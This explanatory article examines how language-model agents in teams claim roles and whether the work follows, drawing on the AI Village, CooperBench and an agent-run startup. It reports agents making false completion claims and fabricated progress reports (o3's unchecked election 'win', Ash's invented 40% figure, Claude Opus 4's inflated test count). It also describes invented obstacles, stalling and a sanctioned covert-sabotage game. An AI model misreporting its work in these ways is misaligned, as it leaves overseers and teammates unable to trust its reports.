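# Declared Roles and Actual Work in Teams of Language-Model Agents

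## What "role" means in a team of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as write. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress. The model only produces text. The scaffold finds an instruction in that text, such as "send this email", carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt. Without the scaffold, the model could still write "I have sent the email" without any email being sent.

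Developers often put several agents on one task. Some give each agent a role prompt, a set of instructions that assigns it part of the team's work. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a familiar design in which a Planner breaks a problem into steps, an Executor works through them and a Reviewer criticizes the answer. Other developers assign no parts and let the agents claim them in a chat ("I will handle outreach"). People use the word "role" for an assigned part, a claimed part and whatever work an agent turns out to have done.

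### The AI Village

Agents work out their own roles in the AI Village, a long-running project that a research initiative called the AI Digest started in April 2025. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the set-up from inside the project. Each agent has its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and a place in a shared group chat. Every one to four weeks the team sets a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity or building an audience on Substack. Between April and December 2025 the Village worked through 16 goals with 19 models. Humans could also write in the chat until the team closed it to them partway through a contest to sell merchandise. The Village started with four agents running for two hours each weekday. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World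 of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

Kozobarich also describes an agent's daily routine there. At the start of a session, the agent's prompt contains its identity, a description of the Village, its available tools and the current goal. The prompt also includes recent chat, a limited history of the agent's computer use and its memory file, which is the text the agent keeps between sessions and rereads. The agent reasons about what to do, takes a single action, such as a click or a chat message, and repeats this loop. After 40 actions, it must stop and decide what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

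Her list includes no role prompt, so agents that want to split up a goal have to agree on the division by talking to each other. That agreement lasts only if their summaries preserve it. Kozobarich observes that repeated summarizing tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts about it. An offer to do outreach if the mail account works could plausibly become, some sessions later, a plain statement that the agent runs outreach.

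Tekofsky calls the events of the Village existence proofs, meaning that they show a behavior can happen but not how often. The Village runs one instance of each model with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from what that memory happens to contain. The models, especially those of early 2025, also struggled to operate a computer by mouse and screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking. An agent that announces a job and delivers nothing may therefore have failed only because it couldn't operate a web page.

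### Four senses of the word

An invented example helps to distinguish the senses of "role". Three agents, A, B and C, are raising money for a charity. The designer's prompts make A the researcher and B the web developer. On Monday A writes in the chat, "I will handle outreach." It then spends the week formatting a spreadsheet of possible donors. B, which has said nothing about outreach, emails forty of those donors. On Friday a person who has read only the chat writes in a summary that A led outreach.

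An agent's *declared role* is the work or title it claims for itself in words. A's declared role is outreach. Its *assigned role*, the one that a designer, a prompt or another agent gives it, is research. Its *enacted role*, the pattern of work that records of its actions show, is keeping a spreadsheet. Tekofsky reports similar behavior in OpenAI's model o3, which regularly left its goals for spreadsheets. An *attributed role* is the role that an observer, human or model, says an agent has, as the summary does here. An observer who opened the sent-mail folders would have attributed outreach to B.

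The forty emails are artifacts, meaning products of work that someone can check outside the chat. A merged code change or a published web page would also count. The evidence for enacted roles comes from artifacts and logs of action. Declared, assigned and attributed roles consist of words, which an agent can produce quickly and in large amounts.

It is hard to say what would have fulfilled A's declaration. Outreach might mean finding addresses, drafting messages, sending them or answering the replies, and on a generous reading even the spreadsheet counts. The declaration also gave no date, so A cannot be judged late. A could fairly be said to have handled outreach, as a manager does, if it had asked B to send the emails, but not if B had sent them unprompted. An observer has to settle these points before opening the logs, because afterwards almost any activity can pass for outreach.

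A declaration that organizes a team also changes what the other agents do. B and C read it, leave the donors to A, and work on something else. If A sends ten emails to donors and B and C send ten each, A has done what it said, but the team has not divided the work. If B and C leave the donors to A and A does nothing, the declaration has still shaped the team's work quite strongly, but nobody writes to the donors.

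### Promises and titles

Saying "I will email the donors" is a different act from saying "I am head of outreach", though both sound like taking on a role. Philosophers use the term speech act for the things people do in speaking, such as promising, resigning or appointing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes J. L. Austin's account of how such acts go wrong. In a misfire, the act does not happen, because the speaker lacks the authority or the hearer does not take it up, as when nobody accepts a bet. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of its standard, as when someone promises to come to lunch without intending to.

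The first sentence works as a promise. According to an older edition of the encyclopedia's entry, the point of a promise is to commit the speaker to a future course of action, which must be under the speaker's control. An observer can therefore check whether the agent later does what it promised. The requirement of control matters because agents can be wrong about what resources they have. Tekofsky reports that o3 hallucinated a phone and a budget, among other resources. An offer to call the donors on a phone that doesn't exist is defective even if the agent makes it sincerely.

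The second sentence could be a self-appointment, which takes effect only if someone has given A the authority or a teammate goes along with it. It could also be a statement of fact, which is true if the team does treat A as its head of outreach. Neither reading implies that A will do anything in particular, just as a treasurer who never opens the books is still the treasurer. To test a title, an observer has to translate it into specific promises, such as approving drafts and choosing whom to contact. If the agent never spelled these out, the observer has to, and the verdict then depends partly on the observer's idea of the job.

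The older edition also has an example, which it derives from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that fits agents well. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his cart. At the checkout the two lists match word for word. If the cart differed from the shopper's list, the mistake would be in the cart, but if it differed from the detective's list, the mistake would be in the list. A declared role is like the shopper's list, and an activity log is like the detective's. A completion claim, an agent's statement that a piece of work is done, ought to be as accurate as the detective's list, but it is written by the agent that was assigned the work.

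### What an agent owes its team when it stops

Agents, like people, may change their plans. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) presents a theory of what a team member owes the others when that happens. It starts from the difference between ordinary traffic and a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and road signs coordinate them, but nobody would call them a team.

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) ask what distinguishes a convoy from ordinary traffic. In their example, one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. Suppose that each intends to do his part and both know this, but the leader then realizes that he doesn't know the way. A rational driver drops a goal that he believes is impossible, so nothing in the arrangement stops the leader from speeding off. Because this could happen, the follower may see the leader take an odd turn,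 wrongly conclude that he has given up, and make other plans.

Their repair is the joint persistent goal. Two agents x and y have such a goal toward a result p when they mutually believe that p does not hold yet, mutually believe that both want it, and each keep at least a "weak goal" toward p until they mutually believe that p holds, that it never will, or that the reason for wanting it has gone. The weak goal does most of the work:

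WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)] ∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))] ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

BEL stands for belief and MB for mutual belief; ◇ means "at some time from now on" and □ "at all times from now on". Either agent x does not believe that p holds and wants it to hold, or x believes that p holds and wants both agents to know this, or x believes that p will never hold and wants both agents to know that. An agent may therefore stop working on a shared task as soon as it thinks the task is hopeless, but it must then try to let the other agent know. Levesque and colleagues add that satisfying a contract includes being ready to show the other party that one has done so, which they use to explain why contracts normally name concrete deliverables and why a contract merely to think about something would be strange.

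Under this theory, A may write "I'm dropping outreach, the mail account is broken" and remain a good teammate. If A had a commitment to outreach, switching to the spreadsheet without telling anyone breaks it. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, prove that a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal. If the other agent refuses, no team forms, and the requester is free of the commitment it took on by asking. A only announced its role, and nobody answered. An announcement that goes unnoticed in a busy chat may not commit anyone.

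In the 1990s Milind Tambe turned the theory into working software called STEAM, mostly for teams of simulated helicopter pilots. His paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork* defines a role as an abstract specification of the activities that an individual or subteam undertakes in service of the team's overall activity. His earlier pilots had followed coordination plans that programmers wrote case by case, and some of these plans failed. In one run a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another the company waited because the orders gave nobody the scouting job. When a role is unfilled, STEAM agents look for a teammate that has the ability and no critical duty elsewhere. The substitute announces the change to the whole team and deletes its old commitments. In the invented case, B took over A's job without announcing it.

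In Tambe's STEAM, an agent reports that a team activity has ended only if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that its teammates do not already know, C_mt is the penalty if they then act at cross purposes, and C_c is the cost of the message. Pilots flying in good visibility need not report each waypoint, because everyone can see it. An agent that has switched to a spreadsheet on its own computer has more reason to report the change, because its teammates can't see it and a chat message takes little effort. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) objects that reaching joint belief across a large, scattered team takes too much communication, and that everyone must commit again when the team replans. This objection matters little for three agents in one chat, but more for 27.

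A deeper worry is that the terms "belief" and "intention" may not suit language models. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) contrasts this "mentalist" account of what messages mean with a "social" one, which defines a message's meaning by the public commitments it presupposes and alters. The social account is more useful to an observer who has only chat and logs, because the observer cannot inspect what A intended on Monday but can read what A took on in front of the others and check whether A did it.

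### Roles with rules behind them

Designers of older multi-agent systems could enforce roles as well as ask agents to follow them. Yang and colleagues list several frameworks in which a role exists independently of whichever agent fills it. Moise+ specifies the organization's structure, functions and obligations separately. OperA treats taking up a role as an explicit social contract. Electronic institutions keep their norms outside the agents. A designer can then *regiment* a norm, making violation impossible, or *sanction* it, allowing violations but penalizing them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives a sample rule for an agent that owes a fee on entering a park, O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, which an agent's reasoning engine can process directly.

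A role prompt contains the same sort of clauses in ordinary prose. Yang and colleagues call it the degenerate case of an organizational role, in which the clauses have "nothing to make them bind". The model reads that it must plan and must not answer, but nothing forces its output to comply. The prompt can still have effects. In their experiments, removing the role prompts also removed most of the specialization. But a designer can't tell from the prompt alone which clauses the agents followed.

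Regimentation is possible with language models too. Yang and colleagues regimented a Planner by forcing its output into a format with no field for a final answer. The designer of the fundraising team could have given a mail account only to A, and B would then have been unable to send its forty emails. That would have kept B from doing A's job, but it would not have made A write any messages. Duties to act, such as "I will handle outreach," are harder to build into an interface than prohibitions.

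### From announcement to division of labor

Someone who reads A's message on Monday and reports on Friday that the agents divided the work has inferred, usually without noticing, that A intended to do what it announced, that it acted on that intention, that the action produced a result, and that the result reflects a division of labor. Any of these inferences can be wrong even when the earlier ones are right.

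The first requires sincerity. Smith and Cohen can prove that a speaker has the commitment it expresses only because they assume that no agent wants another to believe something false, and they note that one can model situations where this assumption does not hold. The AI Village once deliberately set up such a situation. Kozobarich reports that while the agents were building a game together, each secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without being detected. Other agents could not rely on a saboteur's announcement of routine work to tell them what it was actually doing.

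Agents also sometimes fail to do what they say they intend to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggling through short and technically broken sessions, repeatedly promised that this time it would make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. Kozobarich reads this as avoidance of failure. The promise may instead never have reflected a plan, and outside observers cannot tell from the visible behavior which explanation is right.

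Agents can take many actions and achieve little. Tekofsky's team found that Claude agents had attempted to send about 300 emails to promote a benefits screener and a game, but only dozens got through because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Counting attempts would have overstated how much outreach these agents did.

The last inference is the easiest to miss because the agents have done real work by then. Yang and colleagues use the term functional collapse for a cycle in which Planner, Executor and Reviewer each assert their own final answer. The team may well submit a correct solution, but all three agents have acted as solvers, one after another, despite their different titles. In the fundraising example, A, B and C would all write to the same forty donors.

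Agents can also settle into a pattern of work that none of them announced. B did the outreach without declaring anything. If B keeps doing so for weeks, and A and C leave the donors to B, the team has a division of labor, meaning a lasting difference in which agents do which parts of the shared task, though nothing in the chat would show it.

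## Roles announced and not carried out

In the AI Village's first fundraiser, in spring 2025, the agents split the social media platforms among themselves. According to AI Village's own *Season 1 Recap*, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Twitter, kept up a working campaign. The fundraiser still raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The models are now several generations old, so the episode is no guide to what current agents would do. But the agents fell short in several ways that later agents have repeated.

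o1 took Reddit. It left comments to collect karma, the points a new account needs before some of Reddit's forums accept its posts, and Reddit suspended it as a bot before it got that far. GPT-4.1 took on tasks such as opening a Twitter account and then aborted them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to set up a fundraising page on JustGiving while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working at the same time, succeeded. o3, which replaced o1 on the thirteenth day, settled on making images for the campaign, and in this case the work did follow. It produced images in Canva and ChatGPT and eventually got them to the other agents, despite a lot of trouble with file sharing.

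When an agent announces a role and does not carry it out, one of five things has usually happened: the agent never began, it began and dropped the work, something outside the team blocked it, it coordinated or documented the work instead of doing it, or someone else did the work. Each case requires different evidence. Only a complete log can show that an agent never began. To confirm that something blocked the agent, an observer has to find a record of the barrier, such as a suspension notice or a bounced email, because the agent's complaint does not establish that the barrier existed. To learn that someone else did the work, the observer also has to read the other agents' logs.

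### Never begun

*Generative Agents* (2023), an early simulation, ran 25 agents on GPT-3.5 in a simulated town called Smallville for two game days. One agent, Isabella, was given the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café. She carried out her role as host by inviting guests, gathering materials and getting help with the decorations. Twelve other agents heard about the party, and five came. When researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicts, including a painter who was busy with his next show. The other four expressed interest in the party but had not planned to go on the day.

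Any of those four agents could have walked to the café, but none of them planned to. The software behind each Smallville agent retrieves memories based on how recent, important and relevant they are, and an intention that it fails to retrieve has no effect on what the agent does. One agent, Tom, remembered that he meant to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party but couldn't remember whether there was a party.

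The four agents who expressed interest but did not attend are weaker evidence of broken promises than they first appear. They expressed that interest in interviews, when the researchers asked about it. The researchers also observed that the agents were too cooperative in general. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down a suggestion, even one that suited her poorly. The four agents' interest may therefore have been just a polite answer to the question. An observer can conclude that an agent's expressed interest did not predict attendance, but not that the four had committed to attending.

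A more recent case from the AI Village is harder to classify. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, GPT-5 spent more than eight days in a row declaring that it was about to complete a level in a role-playing game. The two files that would prove completion finally appeared on Day 385 of the Village. Claude models write these summaries of Village goals, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. This one also mentions months of near-misses. GPT-5 may have been trying and failing during those eight days, or it may not have started, and its chat messages would look the same in either case.

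### Begun and dropped

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes early. Kozobarich reports that the Village eventually needed an automatic nudge to remind idle agents that they had time left, and that only repeated nudges brought Sonnet 4.5 back to work. Its return suggests that the technical faults in its sessions did not make work impossible. A promise made at the start of a session was not enough to keep it working.

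The effect of such reminders may not last. Claude Fable 5.1, an agent that joined the Village in September 2026 aiming to write a much-cited AI safety paper, studied the Village's own logs. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, another model-written summary, reports that the agent found no lasting change from 1,574 automated nudges in the chat, while a single edit to the agents' standing prompt raised their use of one kind of comment from 0% to 78% within three days. Agents reread their standing prompt at every step, but chat messages scroll away, including any that assign a role. However, this is one agent's analysis of its own community, and writing a comment takes much less effort than sustained work.

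An observer can also mistake waiting for giving up. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that in August 2026 dozens of the nudges went to agents that said they were holding back on purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna received the most and replied that it was waiting for consent before acting. The Village's creator, Adam, switched the nudges off "for now". An activity log would show only that an agent was idle, even if it was keeping a promise to send messages only after someone approved them.

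Agents also drop work over imagined obstacles. In summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was doing very well at a game but gave up because the screen would not scroll, even though there was nothing to scroll to.

### Blocked from outside

o1's suspension is a clean example because Reddit, and not o1, ended the work. The log excerpt on AI Digest's profile of o1 covers its last two days in the Village. It was looking for local media outlets, checking whether a press email had bounced and fixing a shared file for GPT-4.1. None of those sessions was on Reddit. A reader who knew only these entries could conclude that o1 had wandered off from its platform, when it had lost access to it and was still promoting the fundraiser by other means.

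In 2026 the strictest barriers to outreach came from the Village team. After the Claude agents' mass emails of 2025, the team told agents not to send unsolicited messages, and it later gave them a tool for requesting approval. During the April 2026 fundraiser, a bug in this tool lost a whole day's requests. Later that year, when 22 agents each pursued a separate goal from July to November, missing logins stopped posts to GitHub and a quarantine held back emails to researchers. Administrators turned down two requests from DeepSeek-V3.2 to contact strangers, calling the messages "unwelcome". When an agent in that setting announces "I will handle outreach", it is promising work that depends on someone else's permission.

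Agents' reports of what is blocking them are unreliable. According to AI Digest's history of the Village, during a week of debates in September 2025 the agents turned to cataloguing supposed software bugs, although Adam repeatedly told them to get on with the debates, and 48% of the bugs they reported could not be reproduced. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that when the team let each agent choose its own goal that December, the agents again began by documenting computer bugs, until a member of the team pointed out that most were user error. During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a human supporter told it that it could. It then published the campaign there.

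The JustGiving episode is close to a controlled comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same task on the same website at the same time, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. The website was therefore usable by agents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed because of its own limitations.

### o3 puts itself in charge

No Village agent claimed roles as freely as o3. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* gives the fullest account, starting with the goal after the fundraiser, when the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 took charge of organizing the event, but humans in the chat urged the agents to hold an election instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted for o3 to stay on, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained by accident because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default and wrote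 a list of pros and cons to support this.

Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 claimed, without checking, that it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes had gone against o3, which then gave up the position. Apart from the made-up result, o3's claim to the position had rested on one teammate's vote and a tie.

While planning the same event, the agents wanted to call a venue, but none of them had a phone. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how Opus realized that it couldn't make the call, Sonnet emailed the Village team to ask them to make it, and o3 insisted that it was handling it. Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a viewer offered to call, then noticed that the agents could book online. Tekofsky reports that o3 told the whole team to rely on it for calls to venues. This could have done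 more damage than saying nothing, because teammates who believed o3 would have had no reason to look for help. The event took place in a public park that needed no booking. About 25 people came, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025).

o3 made claims of this sort repeatedly. At one point it insisted that it owned an account on the survey service Typeform that belonged to Opus. In July 2025 the team asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended work and then test themselves on it. o3 put itself in charge of the master tracking document and logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. It later spent days trying to scroll through the version history of a spreadsheet, and during a contest in August to complete as many games as possible it spent the week searching its browser history for another one.

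The benchmark tracker differs from the telephone in that o3 carried out its declared role of keeping the tracker. However, it neglected the role the team had assigned to every agent, which was to take the tests. Checking only whether o3 did what it said would not have revealed this.

The profile Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for AI Digest's *o3* is kinder. It describes o3 as the agent that built things while others debated strategy, citing the donation tracker and the Google Forms that o3 set up. Both accounts can be right, because a fundraising team has some use for a donation tracker, but a self-appointed record keeper has very little to contribute to a contest in which each agent has to produce its own results.

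Tekofsky found no statement by o3 that it intended to deceive. She suggests that it assumed ownership by default and was always first to fill a gap. AI Digest's tally of delegations is consistent with this. o3 had a net 0.4 delegations an hour, meaning that it directed others more often than they directed it, while the six other early agents were all at about zero or below. But the tally doesn't measure how often anyone followed o3's directions. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as leader after winning an election runoff by seven votes to one in January 2026. It chose an interactive fiction game as the week's project, and the team started building it.

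### Coordinating and documenting in place of the work

o3 was an extreme case of a common habit. During the 2025 fundraiser the agents spent so much time on Google Docs, progress trackers and reports that the Village team had to urge them to do something else. They also duplicated the tracking itself. In the benchmark project they wrote documentation for two weeks before the team told them to start testing.

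Kozobarich describes agents that were given a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and planned a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the hunt had grown into a worldwide project with time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and o3 had started on a flowchart. Each addition made sense given the one before, since a hunt needs locations, locations may need metadata, and metadata may need a dashboard. She compares this to an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents were supposed to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The text grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

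In April 2026 the Village team repeated its first goal, with newer agents raising money for Doctors Without Borders. The agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, so they built public receipts and checks around the official donation links. Their motto was "Verify the rails, not the custodians." Kozobarich judges that they put more effort into building and promoting these checks than into reaching donors. She grants that outreach was harder for them because they had rules against contacting strangers and hesitated to open social media accounts. But she writes that even within what they could do, they treated verifiability as the obstacle to donations.

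One of the campaign's messages supports her reading. On Day 371, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted an update to a forum for effective altruists, who might well donate. The post announced a confirmed $115 from three supporters and gave readers two places to check the total, a tracker with "verified updates" and a machine-readable file on the state of the campaign. It included no explanation of what a donation would pay for.

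The campaign ended with $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the difference mainly to a smaller human audience, so verification explains at most part of it. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, when they could still talk to the agents in the chat, and by 2026 an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. She also reports that most of the 2026 promotion went to other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which she compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new tasks.

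The agents also made things for people, including two YouTube videos, a trivia quiz and a game about medical supply logistics. Documentation and misdirected promotion took up much of the campaign but did not replace outreach entirely.

Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, later turned to record-keeping too, but unlike o3 in the benchmark project, it did the central piece of work first. It wrote its paper, released more than 20 versions and froze the text on October 1. The rest of its goal, getting citations, was then outside its control, and it spent five weeks on a daily routine of counting downloads. The agent itself concluded that this record "measures almost nothing about citations".

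### Done by someone else

In October 2025 the team asked each agent to build its own website. Five agents put theirs online without help. Grok 4 spent days stuck in web interfaces, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then built and published Grok 4's site from scratch. A visitor would naturally have assumed that Grok 4 had built the site.

A group can also take over an agent's job without anyone volunteering to do so. Before the election that DeepSeek won, GPT-5 claimed the job of running it and drew up a detailed timetable and a ballot on Google Forms. AI Digest reports that the ballot never went online. The agents waited until almost an hour after the deadline and then voted in the chat.

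Not every such case is a failure. From July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was assigned to help all the other agents achieve their goals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing serial fiction. When Gemini's command-line tool failed for several days in September, Gemini pasted whole manuscripts into the chat and Opus 4.8 published them. They continued this way for months, through several books. Gemini published little of its own work in that period, but it had handed the job to an agent whose role was to accept it. A table of who published what would not distinguish this division of labor from the rescue of Grok 4's website. The difference appears only in the messages between the agents.

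### Promises between coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents under controlled conditions, which the Village cases lack. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents get the same code repository and are each assigned a feature to add. They work on separate copies and cannot see each other's files, but they can send messages at any time. Each agent may take up to 100 actions. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict, so the agents have to agree on who edits what.

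Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. In a small follow-up on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why pairs failed. They attributed 32% of the failures to commitment, meaning that an agent did not do what it had promised. In their example, an agent promises to add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later reports the work complete, but the check is not in the merged code. Another 26% came from poor communication, such as an unanswered direct question. The largest share, 42%, came from what they call expectation, where one agent says clearly what it is doing and its partner acts as if that work were not happening.

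The 32% is a share of 50 failures, not of all promises, so it does not measure how often agents keep their promises. The category also includes promises too vague for a partner to check. Even so, agents did break concrete commitments in short tasks with well-defined goals. The expectation failures matter just as much for a division of labor. In those cases the announcing agent may have done its part, but its partner heard the announcement and did not adjust its own work to fit.

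The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits for most of the models but made no significant difference to success. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also contained more mentions of specific line numbers. One pair agreed exactly on who would edit which lines but still failed, because they never discussed what values the code should use.

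Khatua and colleagues found some successful runs in which the agents had divided the roles. In these runs, both agents explicitly confirmed the split. A declaration by only one agent is easy to miss. Such cases were rare, and the researchers picked them out after the fact, so confirmation may be something that better-coordinated pairs do rather than a cause of their success. An experiment that required confirmation in half of the runs could settle the question.

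### Why the work does not follow

Outside barriers fully explain why o1 did not carry out its Reddit role, and they explain part of the shortfall in the Doctors Without Borders campaign. They explain much less of o3's conduct. All three agents in the venue episode lacked a phone, but only o3 claimed to be handling the call. Nothing prevented o3 from taking the benchmark tests, which other agents at least attempted.

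Distraction by human visitors may explain why agents neglected their roles in spring 2025, when visitors persuaded them to program an arcade game, watch cat videos and tutor mathematics in Spanish. But the agents also strayed from their task during the benchmark project, which began after the team had closed the chat to humans. They wrote two weeks of documentation, and o3 kept its tracker. This rules out human visitors as the main cause, but agents can also distract one another, and several lost hours to a contact list that o3 had invented.

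Kozobarich argues that agents lack a stable signal for when a goal is complete, so they invent their own, which can make them stop too early or keep producing indefinitely. The theory fits both Sonnet 4.5 and the scavenger hunt, and it would also account for some successes in the second half of 2026. Claude Opus 5, assigned to disprove mathematical conjectures, ended with about 480 disproofs after four months and retracted 15 others. Its task had a clear signal of completion, because a counterexample either works or does not and other agents could check it.

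A clearer unit of progress may also have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (AI Digest, 2026) reports that the model spent a week in June 2026 investigating a "hostile environment" inside a text adventure and completed no games. Over the following months it produced thousands of chapters and poems with Opus 4.8. A fixed lack of diligence can't explain both results. But language models are also better suited to writing than to operating a game, and that may explain the difference instead.

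A fundraiser ought to be a hard case for this theory, because everyone can see the running total. Yet the 2026 agents misjudged their progress. For part of the campaign they believed the 2025 total was $232 and celebrated beating it, until Adam told them it was close to $2,000. They raised their target at once, and after another push from the team they produced more pages, videos and games. The clearer target increased their output, but much of the effort still went into material that few donors saw. CooperBench is an even harder case for the theory. An instruction such as "Add this check at these lines" has an obvious point of completion, but agents failed to reach it even though no visitors distracted them and no websites shut them out.

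The remaining possible explanation is that announcing a role takes little effort and carries little risk. A chat message takes a single action, and an agent that sends one seldom faces consequences if the work never appears. o3 made unfounded claims for months before the Village team removed it. This accounts well for the surplus of claimed roles, including the phone calls that o3 could not have made. It can't by itself explain the missing work, because o3 announced just as easily that it would make images, and it made them. Because announcements are so easy to make, they carry little information about whether the work will follow. That depends on other things, such as whether the agent can do the task and whether the commitment is still in its prompt when it acts.

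Khatua and colleagues suggest making promises easier to check, for instance by having an agent paste the first line of the function it has written. A partner could then notice that the function is missing before relying on it. This should help a good deal if the main problem is that announcements go unchecked. If agents mostly fail because the commitment has dropped out of their working context, a reminder in the standing prompt should help more.

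### Newer models

The Village team believes that later models do better. Tekofsky reports that, at the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets and making up resources. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 in a tournament and 18 exhibits to its 8 in a virtual museum. She adds that late-2025 agents stayed on task longer but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious things. GPT-5.4's searches and Claude Fable 5.1's download counts, both from 2026, fit that description.

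A small count from late 2026 also measured follow-through on requests between agents. When Claude Fable 5.1 asked other agents to do something, they agreed 84% of the time and followed through 79% of the time, over 29 requests. When other agents asked Claude Fable 5.1, it agreed 90% of the time and followed through 80% of the time, over 10 requests. These rates suggest that agents which agree to a specific request mostly carry it out. They don't cover broad roles that an agent claims unasked, like most of o3's.

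Tekofsky warns that Village events are existence proofs, with one instance per model, and this applies to the improvements as much as to the failures. The newer models also worked on different goals, for more hours a day and with different teammates. o3's record may be partly due to an early note in its memory file that it was in charge. Her team has also given a few Village goals to one agent working alone, which typically did about as well as the whole Village.

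## Reports of work that was never done

A completion claim is a statement that a task has been done, such as "I have emailed the donors." Anyone who can open the sent-mail folder can check this claim at once, whereas a promise to email the donors can't be called false until the agent has had time to act. If nobody checks, a false completion claim can do more damage than a broken promise. Teammates may eventually notice that promised emails haven't gone out, but when an agent reports that it has sent them, the others cross the job off, and the role looks filled although nobody is doing the work.

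### Progress on an app that nobody was building

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup staffed almost entirely with agents, to test what agents can do. He regularly received reports of work that had never been done. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists an agent co-CEO, a head of sales and marketing, a head of human resources and a junior sales associate. Another agent, Ash, held the titles of chief technology officer and chief product officer. Ash once gave Ratliff a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, when no development work had taken place.

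The report was believable partly because a chief technology officer might well write one like it. Ash's title suggested that somebody was improving the app, and the 40% figure suggested that Ash was doing that job. The news site Futurism quotes Ratliff as saying of the development, user testing and marketing his staff had described, "It was all made up." He told Ash, "I only want to hear about the stuff that's real."

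Ratliff has also said that "10% of the stuff they tell me is completely made up", though this is his impression rather than a measurement. He couldn't know in advance which claims were false, and he found that constantly checking the agents' work made more work for him. Much of what the agents did was real. In a highly structured environment, they produced a working prototype within three months, and their app, which browses the web on behalf of people who want to procrastinate, has some users.

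Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly claimed, during the AI Village's merchandise contest in summer 2025, to have sent outreach emails and to have Instagram and Google landing pages for its online store. Tekofsky recounts that a fan then emailed the model to point out that none of this was true. False claims about outreach are harder to catch than false claims about web pages, because outsiders can check a page by trying to load it but can't tell whether an email was sent unless they were supposed to receive it.

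Agents can also make false reports as soon as they join a team. According to AI Digest's model-written summary of the story event, o4-mini announced on its first day in the Village that the team's story was about 4,500 words long. It had never opened the story, which was scattered across several documents. Adam told it that it was making things up and would confuse the other agents.

### Work that fell short of the report

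An exaggerated report can be harder to expose than a pure invention, because the agent has some work to show. In the benchmark project, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky reports that it had done only a fraction of them. It moved through the tasks very fast, so a count of its actions would have made it look busy, but it often described a document instead of writing it, or built a web interface that did nothing. In one case it made a superficial attempt to test its product, gave up, and reported success along with several features that it had imagined.

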